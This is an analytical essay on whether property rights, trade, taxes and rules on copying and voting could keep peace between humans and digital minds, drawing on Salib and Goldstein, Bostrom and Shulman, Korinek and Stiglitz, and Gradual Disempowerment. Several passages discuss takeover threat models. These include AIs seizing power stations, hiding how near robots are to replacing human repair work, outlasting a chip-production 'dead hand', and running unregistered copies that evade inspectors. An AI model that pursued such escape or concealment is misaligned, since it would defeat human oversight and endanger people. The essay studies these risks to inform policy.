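In their model, each side gets 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. A side that attacks while the other holds back gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. A side gets more by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

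However, courts can enforce small contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. If each such trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, slightly more than a surprise attack is worth. Peace is then the better choice for both, although a side that expects an attack would still do best to strike first.

Salib and Goldstein ignore that distant gains usually count for less. They say that including this would only raise the number of trades needed, but that is true only if the trades come quickly. If each trade were worth 1 percent less than the one before, an endless series would be worth only 300. If gains lost 5 percent of their value a year, the two sides would have to make about 85 trades a year for peace to be worth 5,000.

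They also accept that their plan fails if people have nothing to offer. Trade in land and other resources could keep the peace only until the AIs had bought what they wanted. After that, peace would depend on human labour. An AI might hire people who were worse than it at every task if this saved it something scarce. If chips were its main limit, it could pay people in food and electricity to maintain its servers, which would free its chips for more valuable work. If energy were the limit, keeping people alive would use up the energy it needed, and it would do better to seize the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark."

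At present, chips are the tighter limit, because they cost far more than the electricity they use. People could find work and still be easy to replace. If the woman who packed boxes in the earlier example disappeared, her customers would lose nothing, because a digital mind could pack the boxes at the same cost.

Salib and Goldstein support their case with research on human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. That result fits Assadi's argument at least as well, since participants gained an interest in peace by owning shares, without hiring anyone.

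### Alaska, Russia and Japan

Assadi often uses Alaska as an example. He values the property there, excluding what the federal government owns, at about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could strip Alaskans of their rights by constitutional amendment and would win any war that followed. He thinks they don't do this partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because it would damage everyone's trust in property.

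Other Americans would also gain little by seizing Alaskans' property, about $3,000 each if some 340 million people shared it. Digital minds would gain far more by robbing humans if humans still owned half the economy when their labour lost its value. Alaskans also produce oil and fish, so their safety is weak evidence about how people whom nobody needs would be treated.

Mass seizure of property can reduce output. Under war communism, from 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks took over Russian industry without compensation and requisitioned the peasants' crops. On AXRP, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, though a civil war was also doing damage. But the Bolsheviks were taking property from people whose work they needed. If digital minds withheld the farmer's rent, the solar panels would keep running, and output would fall only if other owners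 and workers expected the same treatment.

Postwar Japan is a closer comparison, because its landlords lived on rent within the same legal system as everyone else. After the Second World War, the government, under American occupation, made them sell roughly a third of the country's farmland for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless. Their tenants became owners, and the economy grew rapidly for the next two decades. Few investors seem to have concluded that the government would take their factories next. However, the landlords kept their lives, their votes and some of their land.

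### Conquered peoples

Conquerors have often left the conquered some property. Assadi notes that some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule, and that the Mongols dropped a plan to turn China into pasture when an adviser suggested taxing the Chinese instead. But the princes helped the British govern, and the Chinese farmers grew the crops that paid the taxes. People whose work had no value could not protect themselves in either way.

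The Cherokees had little that white settlers wanted except land. According to Assadi, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to adopt modern farming so that they could live on perhaps a tenth of their land and give up the rest in a partly forced sale. The Cherokees did adopt it, but Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties and expelled them anyway. Assadi considers this unjust, and also irrational because tribes further west learned not to trust the United States. But settlers went on buying and improving farms, apparently without fear that the government would expel them too.

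Filan points out that even Jefferson's plan took most of the land, and Assadi agrees that it was economically rational. Digital minds might make humans a similar offer. If people lived on bread, digital minds could take more than nine-tenths of today's farmland without starving anyone.

Settlers in Tasmania took everything from the islanders, who had lived apart from the rest of humanity for about 10,000 years before Europeans arrived around 1800. Assadi says the settlers had no authority to negotiate with and the two sides had never shared a system of property. The colonists killed many of the islanders and moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where nearly all of them died, although Aboriginal Tasmanians have descendants today. There was some negotiation, however. In 1846, exiles on the island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had given up their country under an agreement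 and had kept their side of it. If so, the colonists could make a deal but had no reason to keep it once the islanders were powerless.

The spread of farming suggests a similar pattern. Some foragers survived into modern times, but mostly in deserts, the Arctic and deep forest, where farming was difficult. Digital minds would also have little use for some places, but they could use flat, sunny farmland near power lines.

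| Weaker group | Did the stronger side need its work? | Did they share a property system? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaskans | Yes | Yes | They keep their property |
| Russian owners and peasants, 1918–21 | Yes | Yes, until the seizures | Seizure, then economic collapse |
| Indian princes under British rule | Yes, to govern | Partly | Some kept their lands |
| Japanese landlords after 1945 | No | Yes | Forced sale, then rapid growth |
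| Cherokees in the 1830s | No | Partly, through treaties | Expulsion |
| Tasmanians after 1800 | No | No | Loss of all their land, and most of their lives |

People living on rent from digital minds would be in the Japanese landlords' position. A shared legal system may therefore protect people from the fate of the Tasmanians but not protect all their property. Assadi himself expects wars and revolutions to continue and some owners to lose their property. He puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

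### Why a good deal may not hold

Even selfish rivals usually have a reason to avoid war, because fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than that.

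The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states ever fight if such deals exist. Sometimes they misjudge each other's strength, and each side has a reason to bluff. They may also face a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to honor the terms once it grows stronger.

Suppose humans and digital minds share a flow of resources worth 100 a year for 100 years, or 10,000 in total. Humans have a 10 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 1 percent chance next year. The winner takes everything that remains, and war costs each side 200. For humans, fighting now is worth

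0.10 × 10,000 − 200 = 800

Fighting is worth 8,800 to digital minds. If they instead agreed to give humans 10 a year for the whole century, humans would get 1,000 and digital minds 9,000, so both would do better than by fighting.

Next year, though, digital minds could threaten war to get a better deal. With 9,900 left to divide, fighting would be worth

0.99 × 9,900 − 200 = 9,601

to them. They would not accept less, so humans could keep at most 299. Even if humans also received all 100 of this year's flow, waiting would be worth no more than 399 to them. They would do better to fight now, even though they would probably lose.

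The sudden drop in human strength causes this war. If the chance of winning fell only from 10 to 6 percent, waiting could be worth as much as 894, and the two sides could agree. Humans whose chance was already 1 percent would have no reason to attack, because they would expect to lose more than they gained.

A promise does not solve the problem if the stronger side can break it without losing anything. The fear that Assadi describes might solve it by giving digital minds more to lose. Suppose that if they seized human property next year, they would lose another 500 through strikes and reduced investment among themselves. War would then be worth only 9,101 to them, and waiting could be worth up to 899 to humans. Digital minds would keep the promise because they needed to trust one another, even if they needed nothing from humans.

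Salib and Goldstein accept that a rising power tempts its rival to strike early. They think this makes it hard to believe a simple promise not to shut AIs down. They rely instead on growing gains from trade to make peace more attractive, but people with nothing to sell could not count on trade to protect them.

A very small human share would be easier to protect than a large one. In the example, digital minds would lose about 2 percent of what remains in a war, so they would rather leave humans 0.01 percent than fight for it. They would no longer have that reason to leave it alone if they could take it without losing so much.

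### Control of power, chips and repair

Humans can make war damaging to digital minds for as long as those minds depend on them for electricity, new chips and repairs. Salib and Goldstein argue that a switch for turning off every dangerous AI would make an attack less attractive even if it had only a moderate chance of working. They also suggest a "dead hand", a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs defeated humanity.

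A threat to halt chip production is more believable than a threat to cut off electricity, because people need power for hospitals and water pumps but could live without the newest AI chips. If chips last about five years and their ages are evenly spread, digital minds would lose about a fifth of their computing power in the first year after production stopped and nearly all of it within five. A digital mind that could stockpile chips or build a hidden factory would be less vulnerable.

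This leverage would shrink as robots took over the work. Striking technicians would have little power over digital minds whose robots could replace a failed circuit board, and no human could easily reach a chip factory on the Moon. Companies might hand over the work one task at a time because robots did it more cheaply, without anyone deciding to give up control.

The loss could also be sudden. If robots could do everything needed to keep a data centre running except repair its transformers, human technicians could still shut it down, so humans would keep most of their bargaining power while doing very little of the work. Once robots learned that last job, humans would lose that bargaining power, much like the fall from 10 percent to 1 percent in the example. Digital minds would have a reason to hide how close robots were to learning it, and humans who suspected this would have a reason to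 act first.

### Evidence that could decide it

Researchers could test Assadi's mechanism before anyone's livelihood depended on it by running a simulated economy in which several kinds of AI earn and save money alongside simulated humans. They could make one kind of AI useless and let the others decide whether to divide its savings. If the AIs refused only when they expected to become obsolete themselves, the likely reason would be fear of losing their own savings next. If they robbed the simulated humans and went on trusting one another, Filan would be right that others can safely take property from owners who produce nothing. AIs that recognised the test might behave better than they would with real property at stake.

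Stronger evidence would come from how newer AIs treat the first obsolete AI that has its own money. If they managed its bank and data centre and could easily take its savings, but still let it pay for its server year after year, people living on rental income would have more reason to feel safe. If they deleted it and kept the money, humans could expect little better treatment.

The commitment problem depends more on how long machinery can run without human workers. Engineers could measure this for data centres, power stations and chip factories, and publish the results each year. A rise from days to years over several decades would give humans and digital minds time to adjust their agreements. If the same rise happened within a single year, humans might have only months to decide whether to trust a promise they could no longer enforce.

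## Which rules on copying, voting and land would keep the peace?

Even if digital minds keep their promises and nobody seizes the farmer's field, he could lose most of his income and nearly all his influence under laws that many people consider fair. As long as its population grows slowly, a society can pay everyone the same basic income, give each adult one vote and let people have as many children as they like. It can't do all three for long once a mind can copy itself in an afternoon.

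If governments had $80 trillion a year to share out, 8 billion humans would get $10,000 each. If 8 trillion digital minds had an equal claim, everyone would get about $10. If those minds could also vote, humans would have about one vote in 1,000.

| Digital minds | Equal share of $80 trillion | Humans' share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | 100% |
| 8 billion | $5,000 | 50% |
| 80 billion | $909 | 9% |
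| 800 billion | $99 | 1% |
| 8 trillion | $10 | 0.1% |

The payment would fall below the $6,000 a human needs in the earlier example once there were 5.3 billion digital minds. A digital mind that needs $600 could live on the payment until there were about 125 billion of them, so digital voters might still see no problem long after humans had begun to starve.

Digital minds would also produce things, so the $80 trillion would grow, but it would have to grow a thousandfold to keep the payment at $10,000. Shulman and Bostrom expect claims on such a fund to be "effectively insatiable", because owners could keep adding minds until each earned only what it cost to run, and wages that low would leave nothing to tax.

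If every digital mind could vote, a campaign could manufacture votes cheaply. At 75 cents an hour for an H100 chip, and one chip per mind, running an extra voter for all of election day would cost $18, and running ten million would cost $180 million. A law that made new minds wait a year to vote would raise the cost to about $6,600 each, but a mind with a job could cover that from its wages. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of minds.

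### Bonds and quotas

Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes. They expect governments would soon limit births, because a few people would otherwise bankrupt the welfare system. A government could require parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or issue a fixed number of permits. If those limits would be acceptable for humans, similar limits may be acceptable for digital minds. The rule would depend on how fast a being can reproduce, so it would not discriminate between biological and digital minds.

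A bond would stop people from creating minds that the public then has to support. At a 5 percent return, a deposit of $12,000 would pay $600 a year indefinitely. Deposits for 8 trillion minds would come to 800 times the world's annual output, so the bond would slow copying a great deal at first. But if the cost of running a mind fell from $600 to $6 a year, the deposit would fall to $120, so the bond would restrain copying less as copying became cheaper.

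If copying required a bond, digital minds without savings could not copy themselves, while a bank could make millions of copies. The bond also would not limit voting or competition for land, since a mind that can support itself could still vote and bid for farmland.

A quota on digital minds limits their number directly. It would protect the welfare system and the electorate, and it would keep up the wages of existing minds. The losers would be those who wanted copies but got no permit. The quota would not limit the use of land and power, however, because one fast mind can use as much electricity as a thousand slow ones. Protecting farmland would require a limit on electricity or computer hardware.

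Someone could evade either rule by running unregistered copies on a private computer. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society would need to monitor any hardware that could hold a mind, even if it is privately owned. They suggest a digital inspector that searches the whole machine, reports only whether it found a crime, and then discards its memories of everything else. Both the owner and the government could check the inspector's published code. They also warn that encryption might make some things easier to hide.

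Copying abroad would be harder to stop. If one country let its digital population double every month, that population would grow about 4,100-fold in a year. Countries that kept to the quota would soon be much poorer and weaker than the one that didn't, so the quota would have to cover nearly the whole world. It would also have to cover space, where Bostrom and Shulman expect most future minds to live and where present borders don't apply.

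### Votes shared among copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes duplicates might have to share their own voting power with them. An emulated schoolteacher and 999 copies would then each have a thousandth of a vote, so nobody could win an election by buying computers to run more copies. If 8 trillion ems descended from 8 million scanned people, they would have 8 million votes between them, against 8 billion for biological humans.

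This rule would reverse the injustice in the table. Ems would do nearly all the work and pay nearly all the tax under laws made by humans, who would hold 99.9 percent of the votes. Voters sometimes accept large inequalities in voting power that protect a minority. Wyoming has as many seats in the United States Senate as California, which has about 67 times as many people. But the ems in this example would outnumber humans 1,000 to one and would also be the stronger side.

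If copies had to share their original's vote, minds built from scratch would offer an easy way round the rule, because they have no original. If each new design got one vote, a company could release a million slightly different designs. An em could also edit its copies until they no longer counted as copies, and a court would have to decide how different two minds must be to get separate votes. Bostrom and Shulman would allow a government to limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even though they had the same moral status as other minds, to avoid rewarding whoever made them.

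### Minds built to defend the settlement

Rules on copying and voting are safer if most digital minds want to keep them. Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of happy digital minds who support a protected place for humans and design later generations to support it too. They compare this with how people already protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

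A majority of this kind would prevent digital voters from lawfully abolishing human privileges. One objection is that designers would be manufacturing consent. The philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel have raised similar worries about choosing children's traits by genetic engineering. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to choose some preferences anyway and could make this one mild. This answers part of the objection, but a designer who benefits from the choice might still choose unfairly.

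In *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman say that digital minds capable of informed consent should not be made to work without it, but they don't think consent is enough. One unusually compliant mind could copy itself to meet demand, creating an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all agreed to their terms. They also oppose making minds that would probably suffer, even if those minds were designed to be glad that they exist.

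*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that Bostrom and Shulman's framework treats digital minds too much like people. Its example is propaganda bots that are trained to win votes for a candidate and keep posting after he has lost. It argues that free speech is the wrong way to think about these bots, because being silenced might feel to them as suffocation feels to us, and that the harm happened earlier, when somebody chose what they would want. An AI that wanted only what its owners wanted would also have no use for the compensation that Bostrom and Shulman think it might deserve.

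This criticism applies to minds built from scratch much more than to ems, who would want wages and freedom for ordinary human reasons. It also supports the proposal in one respect, because it implies that the important decision comes when a mind is designed. One of the two authors replied that *Propositions* was the outline of an abandoned book, meant to cover a wide range of possible futures.

A single designer could evade the rule by leaving the preference out or putting in loyalty to himself. The method that would fill a country with defenders of human rights could also fill it with supporters of a dictator.

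### A guaranteed income from land rent

Korinek lists three long-run policies for an economy in which machines and humans compete for a resource in fixed supply: a subsistence income for humans, a "human reservation" of restricted property rights, and steering technical progress.

Paying $6,000 a year to 8 billion people would cost $48 trillion, or 40 percent of what the world now produces. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that a much larger economy could pay for such transfers without becoming less productive. If most of the gains from machine labour go to landowners, a government can tax the rent they collect.

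Suppose the farmer leases his forty hectares for $80,000 a year and the government takes half in tax. He still gets $40,000 by leasing the field and nothing by leaving it empty, so he leases it. He can't reduce the amount of land in response to the tax. The solar company pays the same rent as before, and its panels produce the same electricity. If the government taxed the panels instead, the company would install fewer of them.

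In the version of Barnett's economy described earlier, a thousandfold expansion cuts workers' pay from $60 to $30 and raises landowners' rent from $10 to about $5,000. A tax of 0.6 percent on that rent would replace the lost $30. Workers would need more than that if food prices rose with rents, so Korinek and Stiglitz suggest regularly adjusting payments to keep pace with the prices of land and other scarce inputs.

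The tax would fall on landowners, including anyone who had just spent their savings on a farm. They could not hide the land or move it abroad, though they could argue that most of a property's value came from the buildings. If minds moved to orbit, rents on Earth might drop, reducing the tax revenue.

The same tax could drive people from their homes. A 750-square-metre house plot has room for about 300 server racks, including aisles. If a data-centre company would pay $1,000 a year for the ground under each rack, the plot would have a rental value of $300,000, and a 50 percent tax would come to $150,000. A retired woman who had simply stayed in her home, living on $6,000 a year, could not pay it. The tax doesn't reduce output because the bill is the same however she uses the land, but this also means she can't lower it by living modestly.

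Whether she could stay depends on who receives the revenue. If humans owned a tenth of all land by value and the government divided the whole tax equally among them, the average person would receive $10 for every dollar paid. If the government divided it equally among 8 billion humans and 8 trillion digital minds, the average person would receive one cent for every dollar paid. Because of the welfare problem described at the start of this section, a tax meant to support humans would then force them off their land.

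A government could exempt modest homes from the tax, or let owners postpone it until they sold or died. It would lose some revenue, and it would have to stop companies from claiming the same relief for a server hall by registering it as the home of 10,000 digital residents.

### A human reservation

Korinek and Stiglitz's other way to protect people from rising prices is to stop them from selling what they own. If the law prevented humans from transferring their initial share of the world's land and energy to machines, they could keep eating wheat from their own fields, however much a digital mind would pay for the land. Energy gets used up, so they would need permanent rights to a certain amount each year.

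The reservation could be small. If everyone ate only bread, each person would need 300 square metres of good wheat land. For 8 billion people, that is 2.4 million square kilometres, about the area of Algeria. *Propositions* lists more generous minimums, which Bostrom and Shulman find plausible to decreasing degrees. Each person might get a quadrillionth of the resources in the reachable universe, or 0.0008 percent for all 8 billion. Humanity as a whole might control 10 percent of all wealth and natural resources, a thousand times the 0.01 percent in their better-known compromise.

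A ban on transfers would burden the people it protected. The farmer would have to turn down $80,000 a year from the solar company and keep a field worth $12,000 a year for growing wheat. People who owned no land would gain nothing unless the reservation gave them a share. Korinek and Stiglitz expect many owners to want to sell, because machines could offer more for the land than other humans would.

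Owners would therefore look for ways around the ban. The farmer might grant a 99-year lease, borrow against the field and let the lender take the harvest, or sell to a human who secretly worked for the company. A strict law would have to forbid leases and mortgages as well. In a footnote, Korinek and Stiglitz add that this assumes very intelligent machines do not use their powers to cancel the rights.

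### Steering technology

Governments could also try to change which machines people invent. A company that replaces its workers with machines counts the wages it saves but not the workers' losses, so it may build machines that make people worse off overall. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest ending tax deductions for interest and taxing capital, which would make machines more expensive and give inventors a reason to save capital instead of labour. Shorter patents would bring down prices sooner but might slow invention. Korinek and Stiglitz treat these measures as substitutes for direct payments where governments can't redistribute enough money.

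Markets might help steer innovation toward using less land. In some economic models, inventors concentrate on saving whatever takes the largest share of costs. Korinek and Stiglitz show that if land became the main constraint and other inputs could not easily replace it, inventors would eventually put all their effort into getting more from each hectare. A digital mind that needed half as much land would leave more for growing wheat, unless its owners used the freed land to run a second mind.

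Steering research would mostly burden inventors and their customers, and a company could escape by moving its research to another country. Stopping research altogether would be harder still, because Korinek and Stiglitz think governments might have to halt it well short of general artificial intelligence, and even then could not rule out a graduate student building it in a garage. Steering is likely to give governments more time to introduce the other rules, which may be useful if they use it to set up a land tax.

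### A thousand years of politics in one year

All these rules would need to last. Minds running at 1,000 times human speed would go through a thousand years of politics in one calendar year. If they held an election every four years of their own time, they would vote every 35 hours. National constitutions since 1789 have lasted about 19 years on average, which these minds would experience in about a week.

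Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept their historical frequency but happened on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them. If digital minds ran 1,000 times faster than human brains and had one upheaval every 100 subjective years, a person who lived for 80 calendar years would see 800. For that person to have a 90 percent chance of keeping their rights, the risk of losing them would have to be below about 1 in 760,000 per subjective year.

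The danger may be smaller than the historical record implies. Famine, disease and the death of old rulers have caused many upheavals, and digital minds need not suffer any of them. A new factory or power station would still take months to build, however fast digital minds think. The thousandfold figure also depends on most politics happening between fast minds, but the law could slow politics to a pace that slow minds can follow. A constitution might require ten calendar years to pass between proposing an amendment and adopting it. This would give humans time to object, but a fast mind with a legitimate grievance would wait 10,000 subjective years for a remedy.

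Designing loyal minds doesn't remove the problem, because loyalty can fade over generations. Suppose each generation of designers passed on its commitment to human rights to 99 percent of the minds it made. After 69 generations, only half the population would have that commitment. At the 100 generations a year that Caplan's figures imply, this would take about eight months. Designers could avoid the loss by copying an archived mind exactly, but then they couldn't correct its mistakes.

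Bostrom and Shulman suggest using such copies as "treaty bots", which would permanently enforce a constitution. To reduce the risk of a hidden back door, the less sophisticated side could design the bot and the more sophisticated side inspect it. Humans would have to build the bot while they could still make one strong enough to enforce the constitution. They would have to get the rules right the first time, and *Propositions* also warns against making many permanent choices early.

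### Institutions that no longer need people

Governments might stop enforcing the rules without repealing them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today partly because they can't run without people. Workers receive about 60 percent of American national income, and consumers do about 70 percent of the spending. States need workers to tax, citizens to serve as soldiers and officials, and enough goodwill that most people obey the law without force. Even autocracies have had to educate their people, which helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies.

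If machines could run companies and governments better than people, those that kept humans in charge would fall behind those that didn't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to care what its citizens wanted. Companies could use their new wealth to change laws and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people are rich but have little influence, and a worse one, in which AIs outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Either could happen without any AI planning it. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing these outcomes.

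Every rule in this section depends on this kind of government. A finance minister whose budget came from digital workers would gain revenue by raising the copying quota and lose almost none by letting the human income fall behind food prices.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, doubts that this would happen to everyone. It argues that AIs would not own capital by default, so humans would receive the income from it. If AIs did earn wages, competition might push them down to running costs, and governments could tax anything above that. The notes rate a few people gaining extreme power as far more likely than all humans losing it, unless the AIs had the wrong goals. Presidents and company heads would have truthful AI advisers, see the danger coming and have strong reasons to cooperate against it. Because the change would be gradual, people could deal with problems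 as they appeared.

One proposal would make the human income less dependent on politicians. A government could tax AI companies, give each person a sum to invest and let them spend only the returns. The government wouldn't have to approve new payments every year, though it could still confiscate the investments.

In the paper's discussion, a co-author replied that people who lived on property or taxes would depend on the state more than workers do now, because both rely on the state. Someone can also hold formal power with little real control. Officials still collect British taxes in the king's name, but he has little say in how they are spent. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The history therefore supports the claim that rulers can keep their titles after losing power, but not that they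 give up power without noticing.

It hardly matters to the farmer whether all humans lose power or a few keep it, because either way nobody in power needs him. Oil states give some idea of how he might fare. Saudi Arabia has used oil money to support its citizens without letting them elect a national parliament. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. Setting up strong institutions before the new income arrives may therefore help, although the comparison is imperfect because both countries still need their citizens as soldiers and officials.

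*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that technology will improve without interruption. If progress stalled while AIs still needed human help, people would keep some bargaining power.

### What would settle it

Some of this can be tested before digital minds become numerous. Engineers could hide unregistered AI systems in working data centres and pay inspectors to find them. If the inspectors missed even one in a hundred, a quota would fail quickly, because a hidden population that doubled every month would grow a hundredfold in seven months. Researchers could also have an AI design its successor, continue the chain for a thousand rounds, and measure how much of an instruction to protect a weaker group remained. If the instruction lasted only while someone kept checking it, it would be a poor basis for a permanent settlement.

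The argument about institutions will take longer to test. As AI replaces workers, some governments will depend much less on taxing wages. If their citizens keep their votes and their pensions keep pace with rents, human institutions can probably survive after human labour is no longer needed. But a guaranteed income will depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines if voters lose influence as wage taxes shrink, even in old democracies.
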